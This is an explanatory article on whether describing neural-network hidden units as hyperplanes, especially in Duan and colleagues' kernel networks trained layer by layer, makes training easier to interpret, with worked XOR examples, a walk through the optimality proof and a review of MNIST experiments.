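# Does describing hidden units as hyperplanes make the training of deep networks easier to interpret?

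## What does it mean to call a hidden unit a hyperplane?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set from examples during training. Trained networks often work well but are hard to understand. Anyone with access to a network can print its numbers, but a person can learn very little from a list of several million. Interpretability researchers look for better descriptions.

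One way to describe a hidden unit is by the location of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hyperplane is the set of inputs for which that sum is zero. *On Kernel Method-Based Connectionist Models and Supervised Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2018) builds on this description. It argues that replacing the usual units with ones that are exactly hyperplanes in a suitable space makes the mathematics more tractable and the course of training transparent. Judging that argument requires knowing what the units compute, which space the hyperplane lies in, and what "easier to interpret" would mean.

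### Units, layers and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products to a constant, the bias, to get z = w·x + b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to z. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work an example with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), bias 0.5 and input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), which gives z = 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, turns this into 0.70. The simpler rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so here it would return 0.87.

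In a fully connected network, units are arranged in layers, and each unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. Units between the input and the output are hidden units, and the list of numbers a hidden layer produces for an input is its hidden representation of that input. The output layer receives only the last hidden representation. If two inputs have the same hidden representation at some layer, every later layer produces the same outputs for both.

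Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, which is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, including weights many layers before the output. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by starting at the loss and working backwards, multiplying local derivatives by the chain rule.

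Jurafsky and Martin use the toy example L = c(a + 2b), with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2. The forward pass gives L = −10. The backward pass multiplies the derivative of L with respect to the bracket, which is c = −2, by the derivative of the bracket with respect to b, which is 2. The derivative of L with respect to b is therefore −4. A real network has the same structure with far more steps.

The examples include correct answers only for the output layer. Hidden units receive derivatives instead of targets, so this procedure doesn't specify what a hidden unit should output.

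### The boundary of a ReLU unit

The points where a single unit's z is zero form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. With two inputs, it is the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, and with three, it is a plane. The hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces, one where z is positive and one where z is negative. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points into the positive side.

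The size of z has a geometric meaning too. Start at a point x and walk straight towards the hyperplane, along the direction w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The distance t at which z reaches zero satisfies w·(x − t w/‖w‖) + b = 0, and solving for t gives

t = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖.

This is the signed distance of x from the hyperplane, positive on one side and negative on the other. For the line x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0 and the point (1, 1), it is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

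Now apply the ReLU. It returns zero wherever z is negative, so the unit is off on one whole side of its hyperplane. On the other side it returns z, which is the distance from the hyperplane times ‖w‖. The unit switches on at the hyperplane, and its output then grows steadily with distance. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe first-layer units in this way: the weights set the orientation of the boundary and the bias sets its height. (A unit in a later layer also has a flat boundary in the space of the previous layer's outputs, though in the space of the original inputs that boundary bends.)

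A hyperplane is almost a full description of a ReLU unit. But multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary in place while making every positive output ten times larger, and flipping the signs of w and b leaves the boundary in place but swaps the on and off sides. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three quantities to describe a unit with two inputs: the angle of the boundary's normal, which also determines the on side, the boundary's signed distance from the origin, −b/‖w‖, and a gain, ‖w‖. Duan and colleagues use "hyperplane" more loosely, for the whole function w·x + b, including the gain. This does little harm as long as readers remember that the boundary alone doesn't determine the gain or the on side.

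During training, only examples on the on side of a unit's hyperplane can move it. The derivative of the ReLU is 1 on that side and 0 on the off side, so an example on the off side contributes nothing to the gradient of the unit's weights.

The hyperplanes of several units divide the input space into regions. If n hyperplanes lie in general position in d dimensions, the number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, s) for s from 0 to d. *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) applies this classical result to hidden layers. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, and a hundred lines give 5,051. Within each region the same units are on, so the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, before any final squashing function, is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and its slope can change only at the boundaries between regions.

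For such networks, the geometric description can specify the function completely. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) defines a "hyperplane representation", which consists of the hyperplanes, a weight for each one, and a matrix and a vector for the remaining linear part. It proves that, on nonnegative inputs, two one-hidden-layer networks compute the same function exactly when they share such a representation.

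### XOR by hand

The smallest problem that needs a hidden layer is exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single linear boundary separates the inputs that return 1 from those that return 0. Suppose some w and b made w·x + b positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and not positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two positive values gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation of single units famous in 1969.

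Two hidden ReLU units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin use a solution from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The boundary of h₁ is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which passes through the corner (0, 0). The other three points lie on the side where h₁ is on. The boundary of h₂ is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which passes through (0, 1) and (1, 0). Only (1, 1) lies on the side where h₂ is on. The two units have the same weights and differ only in bias, so the lines are parallel. They are 1/√2 apart.

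| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden representation (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

As the middle column shows, the hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point and (1, 1) to (2, 1). The line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ now separates the classes, which no line could do in the original coordinates. The two points that should give 0 lie on one side of this line and the merged point lies on the other, all at a distance of 1/(2√5), or about 0.22.

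A person can also interpret these two units. h₁ is on exactly when at least one input is 1, which is logical OR. h₂ is on exactly when both inputs are 1, which is AND. The output is "OR but not AND". The factor of 2 is needed because h₁ equals 2 when both inputs are 1.

The network changes its answer along two lines parallel to the hidden units' lines, not along the units' lines themselves. If s = x₁ + x₂, the output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. It crosses the threshold of ½ at s = ½ and s = 3/2, so the network puts the diagonal stripe between those two lines in one class and everything outside it in the other. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) points out that such a stripe solves the task on the training points but fails beyond them. At (3, 0), for example, one input is clearly on and the other clearly off, but the output is −1, on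 the wrong side of the threshold.

Other arrangements also work. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights, with the inputs coded as −1 and +1. The loss fell below their very strict target in 296 runs, and these solutions formed six clusters. One cluster, with 34 runs, is the hand-worked solution shifted to the new coding. In the two largest clusters, with 88 and 83 runs, both units instead share a single line through the origin and face opposite ways, so together they compute the distance from that line. The line slopes the same way as the lines above in one of these clusters and the opposite way in the other. All six types of solution give the right answer on all four points, so the task alone does not determine where the hyperplanes will be.

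### Hyperplanes in a feature space

The XOR network found a space in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. Kernel methods, an older family of techniques, use a space chosen in advance.

A feature map is a function φ that turns an input into a new vector in a feature space. For XOR, one choice is φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). In this three-dimensional space, the plane x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ = ½ separates the two classes without a hidden layer. In the original input space, the plane corresponds to two crossing lines, x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½, which divide the space into quadrants. This classifier gets (3, 0) right. Its boundary is flat in the feature space but not in the input space, and this difference matters whenever we interpret a hyperplane.

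A kernel is the function that gives the inner product of two inputs after the feature map:

k(u, v) = ⟨φ(u), φ(v)⟩.

For the map above, the kernel is k(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₁u₂v₁v₂. A kernel can be read as a measure of similarity in the feature space. Kernels are useful in practice because k can be easy to compute even when the feature space has very many dimensions. The standard example is the Gaussian kernel k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. Here φ sends each input to a function, a bell-shaped bump centred on that input, and the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) explains.

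The space is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other converges to a point in the space. The construction of an RKHS from a kernel k maps each input x to the function k(·, x), takes all weighted sums of these functions, defines their inner product through k, and adds the limits; *Kernel methods in machine learning* describes the steps. "Reproducing" means that the inner product of any function f in the space with k(·, x) equals f(x), so a function can be evaluated at a point by taking an inner product.

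A kernel machine is a linear model in this space:

f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b.

The equation f(x) = 0 again defines a hyperplane, now in the RKHS. An ordinary unit, relu(w·x + b), takes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function. A kernel machine applies its nonlinear function before the weighted sum, so its output is linear in the transformed input. Duan and colleagues replace ordinary units with kernel machines to build what they call kernel networks.

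With a Gaussian kernel, w has infinitely many components, so nobody can list them all. In practice, one writes w as a combination of the images of chosen examples, the centres x₁, …, xₙ, so that the machine becomes f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b. The trainable numbers are then the αᵢ, one for each centre. A person can inspect a list of examples with a coefficient on each, rather than a list of weights on inputs. The machine also takes more computation to run, since it must compare every new input with every centre.

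Distances in the feature space need only the kernel. Expanding the square gives

‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖² = k(u, u) + k(v, v) − 2k(u, v),

the form that also appears in *The role of feature space in atomistic learning* (2020). Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, print it without the factor 2. That is a slip: with u = v their version gives k(u, u) where the distance of a point from itself must be zero. For a Gaussian kernel k(u, u) is always 1, and the squared distance is 2 − 2k(u, v), which stays below 2 however far apart the inputs are.

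We can check this on the XOR network by using its hidden layer as the feature map. The layer maps both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), so all the kernel values between them are 1, and their squared distance in feature space is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should be for merged points. The squared distance between (0, 1) and (1, 1) in feature space is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. The kernel matrix contains the kernel values for all pairs of examples, so it shows which examples a layer treats as similar.

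Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden geometry. Multiplying the weights of h₁ by ten and dividing its weight in the output by ten leaves the function unchanged, but it moves the merged point to (10, 0) and changes the kernel matrix. Theiss and colleagues show that the possible difference in geometry grows as units are added, until two networks with an identical function can have nearly uncorrelated kernel matrices. They also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights among all those connected by their function-preserving changes makes the geometry unique. Their six XOR solutions meet those conditions. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce the smallest version, so a distance between hidden representations is evidence about the function only when a rule like this is applied.

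### Three meanings of "easier to interpret"

People who call a model interpretable may be claiming any of three things, and a description can support one of these claims without supporting the others. The hyperplane description therefore has to be tested against each claim separately, in both kernel and ordinary networks.

In one sense, a unit is interpretable if a person can read what it stands for. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) requires a model's intermediate states to map to concepts a human can read. The XOR units meet this requirement because they can be read as OR and AND. We can read them this way because there are only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and both already have a meaning. With thousands of inputs, the equation of the boundary is just as exact, but it doesn't give us a name for the inputs that turn the unit on.

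Another is that measurements show how training is going and where it fails. Duan and colleagues rightly complain that when a network trained with backpropagation performs badly, the user usually cannot know which part is responsible. Of the 1,000 XOR runs, 704 missed the target, and the final loss alone does not distinguish a badly placed h₁ from a badly placed h₂. Looking at the units' lines sometimes reveals the fault, whether or not anyone can say what each unit was for. If all four points lie on the off side of a unit's line, the unit outputs zero for all of them, so its gradient is zero and plain gradient descent will never move it again. The more ambitious goal of the 2018 paper is to assess each hidden layer during training and "debug" layers one at a time.

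The most demanding test is whether the description predicts behaviour or guides a change that works. *Generative Interpretability* calls for explanations that survive intervention, meaning that altering the internal state should change the output as the explanation implies. The XOR network is again small enough to test by hand. If h₂ is the AND detector that cancels the output when both inputs are on, then moving its line to x₁ + x₂ = 2 should disable it and leave plain OR. The outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, which give OR with the threshold at ½, as predicted.

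For networks that people use, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) goes further and proposes grading interpretability work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Its checklist also includes whether the action beats ordinary alternatives such as fine-tuning and whether it leaves the model's other abilities intact. To meet that standard, someone who moves a hyperplane to change the output must have a reason to move it and no simpler way to get the same result.

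## How does the argument for kernel networks go?

Backpropagation gives a hidden layer no target, so there is no standard for judging a half-trained layer. Duan and colleagues try to supply one. They replace the units of a network with kernel machines, which makes every unit exactly a hyperplane in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. They then prove that, if the output unit is a kernel machine, one can describe an ideal hidden layer without knowing the output unit's weights. A user could therefore train the hidden layer by itself, check it against that description, freeze it and move on to the next.

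Duan and colleagues changed their claim about interpretability slightly over time. In the first version of the paper, posted in 2018, they promised learning dynamics that are "simple to understand". By January 2019 they wrote that a geometric interpretation makes the dynamics "transparent". They kept that word in the version published in *Neural Computation* in 2020, but there they also called the method only "a tentative step toward increasing the interpretability of deep architectures". "Transparent" suits the argument better, because the method shows the user how far each layer's training has progressed, which is different from explaining what the layer has learned.

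### Swapping neurons for kernel machines

A kernel machine, like an ordinary neuron, takes in a vector and returns one number, so it can replace a neuron without changing the network's connections. One can replace a single unit, a layer or the whole network. Replacing every unit of a fully connected network gives a kernel multilayer perceptron, which Zhang and colleagues had also proposed in 2017.

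All the units in layer i share one kernel, kᵢ. If Fᵢ₋₁(x) is the representation that arrives from the layer below, each unit in layer i computes

f(x) = ⟨w, φᵢ(Fᵢ₋₁(x))⟩ + b,

or in practice, with training examples as centres,

f(x) = Σₙ αₙ kᵢ(Fᵢ₋₁(xₙ), Fᵢ₋₁(x)) + b.

A unit in the second layer is thus a hyperplane in the feature space of k₂, which takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs. In terms of the original inputs, the second layer's kernel is k₂(F₁(u), F₁(v)), which changes as the first layer trains. Duan and colleagues see this as an answer to an old complaint about kernel methods, that the results depend on picking the right kernel. They argue that a generic Gaussian kernel is enough because the layers below it reshape the inputs.

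A kernel machine is linear in its weights, so the swap turns questions about the best weights into questions about distances and angles. Duan and colleagues also want to show that the swap sacrifices little expressive power. They bound the network's Gaussian complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random noise. The bound multiplies together, for each layer after the first, the number of units, a smoothness constant of the kernel and a cap on the size of the coefficients. It therefore grows in proportion to the width of a layer and roughly exponentially with depth, much as the bound for ordinary networks does. An upper bound cannot show that a family of functions is rich, so they rely on older results proving that even a single kernel machine can approximate any function under mild conditions.

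### The target and the proof

Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a hidden part F₁ and one output unit f, which is a kernel machine with kernel k. Two constants describe the kernel. Every input must have the same kernel value with itself, c, which is then also the largest value the kernel can take. The greatest lower bound of the kernel is a. For a Gaussian kernel, c = 1 and a = 0. The network should minimise

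(1/N) Σₙ max(0, 1 − yₙ f(xₙ)) + τ‖w‖.

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Otherwise, it increases linearly as the output moves further towards the wrong sign. The second term penalises a long weight vector in the output unit, and the constant τ sets the strength of this penalty.

The hidden layer trains before the output unit exists, so Duan and colleagues compare hidden layers by their potential. Two hidden layers count as equally good if the best output unit on top of each would reach the same value of the objective.

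Their theorem states that a hidden layer is optimal in this sense if

k(F₁(x), F₁(x′)) = c for every two examples of the same class, and

k(F₁(x), F₁(x′)) = a for every two examples of different classes.

In the feature space of k, this means that all examples of one class coincide and the two classes lie √(2(c − a)) apart, the largest distance possible in that space. This arrangement, the target geometry, does not involve the output unit's weights.

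The theorem has two undemanding assumptions. First, τ must be smaller than √(2(c − a)) times the smaller of κ and 1 − κ, where κ is the share of positive examples. With a Gaussian kernel and balanced classes, that means τ below about 0.71. Second, the optimal network must give a hinge loss of zero to at least one positive and one negative example.

The proof is mostly geometry. The image of each example in feature space has length √c, because its inner product with itself is c. Two vectors of length √c whose inner product is also c must be the same vector, so a hidden layer that meets the condition maps each class to a single point. These two points are a distance ψ apart. The output unit must return at least +1 at one point and at most −1 at the other. A linear function can change by at most ‖w‖ψ over a distance ψ, so a difference of 2 needs a weight vector of length at least 2/ψ. A weight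 vector that points straight from one class to the other needs only this minimum length. The hinge loss is then zero, and the objective equals 2τ/ψ.

A shorter weight vector that allows some hinge loss would do worse. Narrowing the gap between the two outputs by one unit lowers the penalty by τ/ψ but raises the hinge loss by at least the smaller of κ and 1 − κ. By the assumption about τ, the decrease in the penalty is smaller than the increase in hinge loss.

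For any other hidden layer, the second assumption implies that some positive example and some negative example have zero hinge loss, so their outputs differ by at least 2. No two images can lie more than ψ apart, so the output unit's weight vector must also have length at least 2/ψ, and the objective must be at least 2τ/ψ.

The argument is sound. The proof requires the *output* unit to be linear in its feature space, and the hidden layer below gets a target because the output unit is a hyperplane. The proof assumes nothing about the hidden units, so they don't have to be hyperplanes too. Duan and colleagues state that F₁ can have any architecture, including a stack of ordinary layers trained by backpropagation.

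### Training one layer at a time

To train a layer towards the target, Duan and colleagues use a loss over pairs of examples, which they call supervised representation similarity. For hidden layer i, each pair contributes

|u(yₙ, yₘ) − kᵢ₊₁(Fᵢ(xₙ), Fᵢ(xₘ))|ᵖ,

where u is c for two examples of the same class and a for two examples of different classes, and p can be any number from 1 upwards. The loss is the average over all N² pairs plus a penalty τᵢt, where t is a function that increases with the lengths of the weight vectors.

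The published statement of the algorithm reverses both u and t. It sets u = a for examples of the same class, which would push each class apart and pull different classes together, and it describes t as strictly decreasing, which would penalize large weights less than small ones. Both are misprints, since an earlier passage in the paper defines u correctly and the experiments use the sum of the weight norms for t. The proofs don't depend on whether t increases or decreases.

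For two classes, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the architecture, and a kernel for each layer after the first.
2. Pass the training examples through the first layer and compute the kernel value of every pair, with the kernel of the second layer.
3. Adjust the first layer by gradient descent until the pairwise loss stops falling, then freeze it.
4. If speed matters, throw away some of the centres that the next layer would use.
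5. Do the same for each further hidden layer, always with the kernel of the layer above.
6. Train the output unit on the labels with the hinge loss.

The kernel in step 2 belongs to the next layer because that layer uses the representation. Anyone who inspects a hidden layer has to use the same kernel with the same width, because two clusters that look far apart under a narrow Gaussian can look like one under a wide Gaussian.

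Step 4 relies on the target geometry. If a layer maps all the examples of a class to the same point, the next layer can represent exactly the same functions with one centre per class as with thousands of centres. If the layer only comes close to the target, the number of centres to drop is a matter of judgement.

Hinton and colleagues in 2006, and Bengio and colleagues in 2007, had already trained layers one at a time without labels, but they then needed backpropagation to finish training. Duan and colleagues claim that backpropagation after their procedure could not, in theory, lower the training objective any further. They claim no more than parity with backpropagation, and write that the framework "does not help the network learn intrinsically superior hypotheses". Their method gives each hidden layer its own loss, which is meant to let users debug the network layer by layer.

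### XOR with one kernel unit

XOR illustrates the target geometry and is small enough that one can check every number. Suppose both layers use the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²). The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) form the positive class, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) form the negative class. Two inputs of the same class are opposite corners of the square, with squared distance 2 and kernel value e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Two inputs of different classes are neighbouring corners, with squared distance 1 and kernel value e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The starting geometry is the reverse of the target, since each input is more similar to the inputs of the other class than to the other input of its own class.

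Now add a single hidden kernel unit with all four inputs as centres, coefficients of +5 on the positive class and −5 on the negative class, and no bias. At (0, 1) it returns

5(1 + e⁻²) − 5(e⁻¹ + e⁻¹) = 5(1 − e⁻¹)² ≈ 2.00.

By symmetry it also returns +2.00 at (1, 0), and −2.00 at the other two corners. The next layer's kernel compares these outputs. Its value is 1 for two points in the same class, because their outputs are equal, and about e⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻⁷, for points in different classes, because their outputs differ by almost 4.

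| Pair of examples | Kernel value of the inputs | Distance in feature space | Kernel value after the hidden unit | Distance in feature space after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 0.14 | 1.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Different classes | 0.37 | 1.12 | about 10⁻⁷ | 1.41 |

With p = 1 and no weight penalty, the pairwise loss falls from 0.40 for the raw inputs to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The output unit needs only two centres, +2 with coefficient +1 and −2 with coefficient −1. It returns +1 and −1 almost exactly. Its weight vector has length √2, which equals 2/ψ in the proof.

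XOR doesn't need the hidden unit. A single Gaussian kernel machine can also solve the problem without errors from the raw inputs, with coefficients of about ±2.5. But its weight vector has length 3.16 instead of 1.41, so its objective is 3.16τ instead of 1.41τ. In the theorem, "optimal" refers only to the value of the training objective, so a network can classify every training example correctly without being optimal.

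The hidden unit is a hyperplane in an RKHS, and in this case one can see what that hyperplane looks like in the plane of the inputs. The unit's output factorises into

−5 (e^(−x₁²) − e^(−(x₁−1)²)) (e^(−x₂²) − e^(−(x₂−1)²)),

which is zero exactly when x₁ = ½ or x₂ = ½. These are the same two crossing lines that the feature map (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) produced.

But the position of the hyperplane doesn't show whether the layer has met its target. Changing the coefficients from ±5 to ±0.5 changes only the gain, so the hyperplane stays where it was, with the same points on the same sides at the same distances. The outputs, however, shrink to ±0.2, and the kernel value across classes rises from 10⁻⁷ to 0.85, which makes the two classes nearly the same as inputs to the next layer. A user could see this failure in the kernel matrix but not in the hyperplane. So the transparency that Duan and colleagues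 describe comes from the kernel matrix, and the hyperplane contributes to it only through the proof.

### When a layer falls short

A Gaussian kernel can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so no hidden layer with finite outputs can satisfy the theorem's condition exactly. Duan and colleagues used Gaussian kernels in all their experiments. In XOR, one could always improve the hidden layer slightly by raising the coefficients further, because the objective does not penalize the hidden layer's weights.

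This gap in the theorem is easy to close for the last hidden layer. Suppose every example's image lies within a distance δ of its position in the target geometry. The ideal output unit has a weight vector of length 2/ψ, so its outputs are off by at most 2δ/ψ, and the objective exceeds its minimum by at most that amount.

A layer that ends up far from the target is a harder case. It is probably also a common one, because real layers have a limited number of units and training may stop early. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a layer to be the best, but it doesn't rank the layers that fail the condition, and the pairwise loss can rank them wrongly. For example, suppose there are three positive and three negative examples and the kernel is Gaussian. Hidden layer A puts two of the positive examples at one point and the third at a distant point with all three negative examples. Hidden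 layer B puts all six examples at separate points, far apart. The kernel value is wrong for 10 of the 36 pairs in A and 12 of the 36 in B, so A has the lower loss. But no output unit can tell A's third positive example from the negative ones, while an output unit on top of B can classify all six examples correctly. With a small τ, B also has the lower training objective.

B is a poor layer, since it captures nothing that examples of a class have in common and would probably do badly on new ones. But a layer's own loss was supposed to show which layer was causing the network's errors. A loss near zero does show that a layer isn't causing training errors. A loss of 0.3 is much harder to interpret, because a network with such a layer may or may not make errors on the training set.

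An earlier version of the paper took this problem more seriously than the published one does. There Duan and colleagues distinguish the best layer taken alone from the best layer for the network, and they bound the error of two consecutive layers by

εᵢ + √εᵢ₋₁ · √(2L Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖²).

Here εᵢ is the largest distance between the actual and ideal outputs of layer i, L is a smoothness constant of the kernel, and the sum runs over the units of layer i. The upper layer's weights therefore multiply an error in the lower layer before it reaches the output. To limit this, they added a penalty on the largest weight norm in each layer, whose strength the user has to tune. The published paper still has a weight penalty in its algorithm but no longer includes the bound or the discussion around it.

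### More layers, more classes, new inputs

The theorem covers one hidden part and one output unit. Duan and colleagues call the extension to any number of layers "trivial". They treat everything below the output as a single hidden part, derive its pairwise loss, use that loss as the objective of a network with one layer fewer, and repeat. Each repetition needs a second theorem, because the top layer now has a pairwise loss instead of a hinge loss. It gives the same target, but assumes that in the optimal network some pair of examples from different classes has a pairwise loss of exactly zero, which is impossible with a Gaussian kernel. The assumption seems removable, since the main inequality in the proof holds without it.

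Every step of the chain still passes on only the location of a minimum. If some layer cannot reach its target, the step above it guarantees nothing, for the same reason that layers A and B came out in the wrong order. Duan and colleagues are more guarded in their later work on modular training, which applies the idea to ordinary networks redescribed as kernel machines. They prove optimality for two modules, write that the idea generalises easily if one analyses a pair of modules at a time, and leave the proofs for more than two to future work.

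Even where the extension holds, it has the odd consequence that every hidden layer gets the same target. If the first layer reaches it, each class is already a single point, and the output unit could sit directly on top. The second and third hidden layers would only have to preserve that result. So depth is useful in this scheme only when the early layers fall short, a situation the theorem doesn't cover. Duan and colleagues describe the same fact more favorably, observing that learning gets easier and easier for the upper layers. *Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights* (Wu, Masoomi and colleagues, 2020) addresses the resulting practical question of how to know when to stop adding layers to a network trained one layer at a time.

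The argument for two classes also doesn't extend automatically to many. Duan and colleagues point out that a problem with many classes can be split into binary ones, such as each digit against all the others. This works if each binary problem has its own network, but not if they share a hidden layer. "3 against the rest" requires the 4s and 5s to coincide, while "4 against the rest" requires the 3s and 5s to coincide, so a layer that met both requirements would map every class to the same point. The obvious fix is to keep all the classes separate and require the minimum kernel value between any two of them. A Gaussian kernel allows this for any number of classes, but the theorem for two classes doesn't prove that this fix is optimal.

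Finally, the target concerns only the training examples. A Gaussian kernel machine with a centre on every training example can produce any outputs on those examples, as long as no two inputs are identical. One hidden unit could therefore bring the training set as close to the target geometry as desired, even if the labels were random. Penalties on the weights discourage this but don't rule it out, so a user who wants to know whether a layer has learned anything general has to compute the kernel matrix on examples that the layer has not seen. The XOR network shows how much the results on unseen examples can differ from those on training examples. At (3, 0), the point that the hand-worked ReLU network got wrong, the hidden unit returns about 0.06 instead of 2, because all the centres are far away. The kernel value between this point and the positive class is about 0.02, compared with about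 0.01 for the negative class. The output unit returns 0.008, which has the correct sign but is far below the 1 that it returns for the positive training examples.

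## What did the experiments with layer-wise training show?

According to the theorem, a kernel network trained one layer at a time can do as well on the training objective as one trained by backpropagation, if each layer reaches its target. Only experiments can show whether real layers get close enough to their targets. The claim about interpretability also needs testing, since a separate loss for each layer makes debugging easier only if it helps the user locate faults.

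### Small kernel networks

The first version of the kernel-network paper, *Learning Multiple Levels of Representations with Kernel Machines* (Duan, Chen and Principe, 2018), presented the networks as an alternative to multiple kernel learning, an older family of methods that combine many kernels into one. Duan and colleagues compared the two on eleven binary classification problems with 140 to 1,000 examples each, repeating every run twenty times with new random splits. Their network had one hidden layer of three to ten kernel machines and used only two Gaussian kernels. It had or tied for the lowest average error on nine of the eleven.

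A support vector machine, which is a single kernel machine with no hidden layer, did almost as well as the kernel network on some of these problems and clearly worse on others. Its error was 23.3% on a diabetes data set, compared with 23.2% for the kernel network, and 7.2% on the Ionosphere data set, compared with 5.0% for the kernel network. A trained hidden layer can therefore improve on a fixed Gaussian kernel, as expected from the argument for kernel networks.

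The next comparison was with backpropagation, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. These are the main results for networks with two hidden layers:

| Network | Training | Centres | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | backpropagation | none | 1.58% ± 0.24 |
| Kernel | layer-wise | all 55,000 training examples | 1.56% ± 0.24 |
| Kernel | layer-wise | 19% of the examples in the output layer, all elsewhere | 1.47% ± 0.24 |
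| Kernel | backpropagation | 10,000 random examples | 3.66% ± 0.37 |
| Kernel | backpropagation | learned during training | 2.45% ± 0.30 |
| Kernel | backpropagation | none (random Fourier features) | 1.92% ± 0.27 |

The layer-wise network had an error of 1.56%, compared with 3.66% for the network trained with backpropagation, but the two runs differed in their centres as well as in their training. Backpropagation through two kernel layers needed so much time and memory that Duan and colleagues could use only 10,000 of the 55,000 training examples as centres. The last row gives a fairer comparison, because its network approximates the kernel with a finite list of random features, which makes backpropagation practical. That network had an error of 1.92%, and its margin overlaps with that of the layer-wise network, so the two count as equally good by the paper's own rule. The margins are also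 about the size one would expect from a test set of 10,000 images, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

The layer-wise networks had another small advantage, because Duan and colleagues tried three losses for the hidden layers and reported the best result. On the task of deciding whether a white shape is convex, the three losses gave test errors of 18.53%, 19.36% and 21.70%. All three favour the same target geometry, so the difference of three percentage points must come from something else. Even the worst error was lower than the 23.28% of the best ordinary network with two hidden layers.

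The results on the other image tasks were mixed. When trained on 10,000 randomly rotated digits, the kernel network with two hidden layers had an error of 10.53%, compared with 13.57% for the best comparable ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, the ordinary network did slightly better, with an error of 11.05% compared with 11.23% for the kernel network.

The second hidden layer of the kernel networks usually added little. It lowered the error on rotated digits from 11.09% to 10.53%, but the error on a task about the proportions of rectangles stayed at 2.24%. This fits the theory, in which a later layer helps only if the earlier ones have not reached the target.

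These experiments suggest that, on small problems, people can train kernel networks layer by layer without losing accuracy, and with much less computation than backpropagation through the full set of centres. They give little reason to think that layer-wise training finds better solutions.

### What Duan and colleagues inspected

To illustrate the transparency of training, Duan and colleagues displayed kernel matrices for a selection of digits in a network with two hidden layers. A darker entry means that two images lie farther apart in the feature space. Before training, the entries form no pattern. After training, entries for pairs of the same digit are light and those for pairs of different digits are dark, with a stronger contrast in the second hidden layer than in the first.

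The matrices make the effect of training easy to see. A user could compute them at every step and watch the classes separate, although the published figure shows them only at the start and end of training. The matrices don't show which strokes or shapes a unit responds to, and none of the figures shows a hyperplane.

A second figure compares the ordinary LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with a version in which Duan and colleagues replaced the output layer with kernel machines. In the modified version, they trained all the layers below the output layer together by backpropagation, using the pairwise loss, and then trained the output layer separately.

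| Data set | Ordinary LeNet-5, test error | LeNet-5 with a kernel output layer, test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.76% | 0.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.34% | 8.67% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 36.42% | 35.87% |

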